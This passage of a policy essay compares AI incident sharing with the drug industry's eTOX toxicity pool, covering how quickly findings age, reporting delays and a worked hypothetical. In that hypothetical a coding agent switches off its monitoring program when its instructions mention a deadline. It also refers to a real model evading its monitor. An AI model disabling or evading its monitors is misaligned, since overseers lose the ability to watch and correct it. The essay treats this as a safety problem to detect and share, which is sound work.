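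Findings about capability are harder to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The drug industry has had a milder version of this problem, since eTRANSAFE members sometimes considered a rare toxic effect too revealing to share. Neither industry has found a way to let rivals learn from such a finding without revealing it.

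**AI findings age quickly.** Suppose an AI finding loses half its value every six months, while a toxicity result loses half in ten years. eTOX had only 15 reports in its database after about 26 months. The value left after that delay would be

AI finding: 0.5^(26/6) ≈ 5%

Toxicity result: 0.5^(26/120) ≈ 86%

The half-lives are invented, and some AI findings stay useful longer than others. A jailbreak may stop working with the next model. But the four Anthropic incidents all came from tests run by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the tests to the open internet. Any other developer that hires a testing firm can learn from that, whatever model it uses.

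**AI developers also need to warn each other about things that are happening now, which eTOX did not do.** eTOX gathered old results over seven years, and the slow pace put nobody in danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, but it came out on 5 November, almost four months later.

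This may be why people who propose AI sharing schemes tend to look elsewhere for a model. The Frontier Model Forum cites aviation and nuclear energy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks information sharing second in importance, suggests an AI version of the centres that companies use to exchange security warnings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to aviation's accident and near-miss reports and to insurers' records of injuries during anaesthesia.

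Those are better models for urgent incidents. They are less useful for evaluation results and failed methods, which are more like the drug companies' archives. Developers could run both a fast channel for alerts and a slower database of checked records.

**Published findings can become training data.** Publishing toxicity data doesn't change how a drug affects animals, but a future AI model may learn from a published account of how an earlier one evaded its monitor. Anthropic left some weaknesses in its monitoring out of its public report, partly to keep them out of training data. For findings like these, a closed pool has a clear advantage over open publication.

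### One invented finding, step by step

Suppose developer A finds that its unreleased coding agent sometimes switches off a monitoring program. It does so in 12 of 400 test runs (3%) when its instructions mention a deadline, and in none of 400 runs without one. A belongs to a pool with a neutral host and eTOX's rules. It could divide the record like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | Other members |
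|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | A's unreleased coding agent | Hidden |
| What the agent did | Switched off a monitoring program | Visible |
| Number of runs | 12 of 400, and 0 of 400 | Visible |
| Trigger | A deadline in the instructions | A decides |
| Full instructions and transcripts | 800 files | On request |
| Suspected cause | A's new training method | Hidden |
| Attempted fix | Extra training, which did not help | Visible |

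A's most important choice concerns the trigger. Suppose developer B's agent has the same flaw, and B wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, B needs *n* runs, where

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.95

If B knows the trigger, *p* is 0.03 and B needs about 99 runs. If B doesn't know it, and only one in 50 of its ordinary tests mentions a deadline, *p* falls to 0.0006 and B needs about 5,000. The trigger shows B where to look, as a chemical structure does for a toxicologist. But it reveals very little about how A built its agent, so A can share it without losing much.

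The table compares how long the finding might take to reach B when A clears it case by case, as many eTOX companies did, and when the members have agreed on the rules in advance.

| Step | Case by case | Rules agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A confirms the finding and writes it up | 3 days | 3 days |
| A's lawyers, security staff and managers clear it | 30 days | 1 day |
| A puts it into the common vocabulary | 10 days | 1 day |
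| The host checks the record | 5 days | 1 day |
| The record waits for the next release | 60 days | None |
| B gets permission to see the full instructions | 20 days | None |
| B tests its own agent | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 130 days | 8 days |

These times are invented, except for the 60 days, which is the average wait when releases are four months apart, as eTOX's were in 2014. If the finding's value halves every six months, it would keep about 61% of its value after 130 days and 97% after eight days. B might also release its agent during the longer delay, which would matter more to B's customers than the finding's lost value.

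Eight days is ambitious but plausible. AISI started its tests on 25 July 2026 and told OpenAI about the problem nine days later, on 3 August. Careful analysis takes longer. Anthropic published its account of Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in those tests 80 days after AISI's report. The fast record should therefore be labelled preliminary, and A should replace it after checking the transcripts properly.

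A sharing rule can help only after someone has found a problem. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR, so even an alert sent as soon as they found it would have come about seven months after the incident.

If B doesn't see the flaw in 99 runs, the flaw could still be present at a rate below 3%. B should add that result to the pool anyway. If several developers report clean results and only A's agent switches off its monitor, A has better reason to suspect its new training method.
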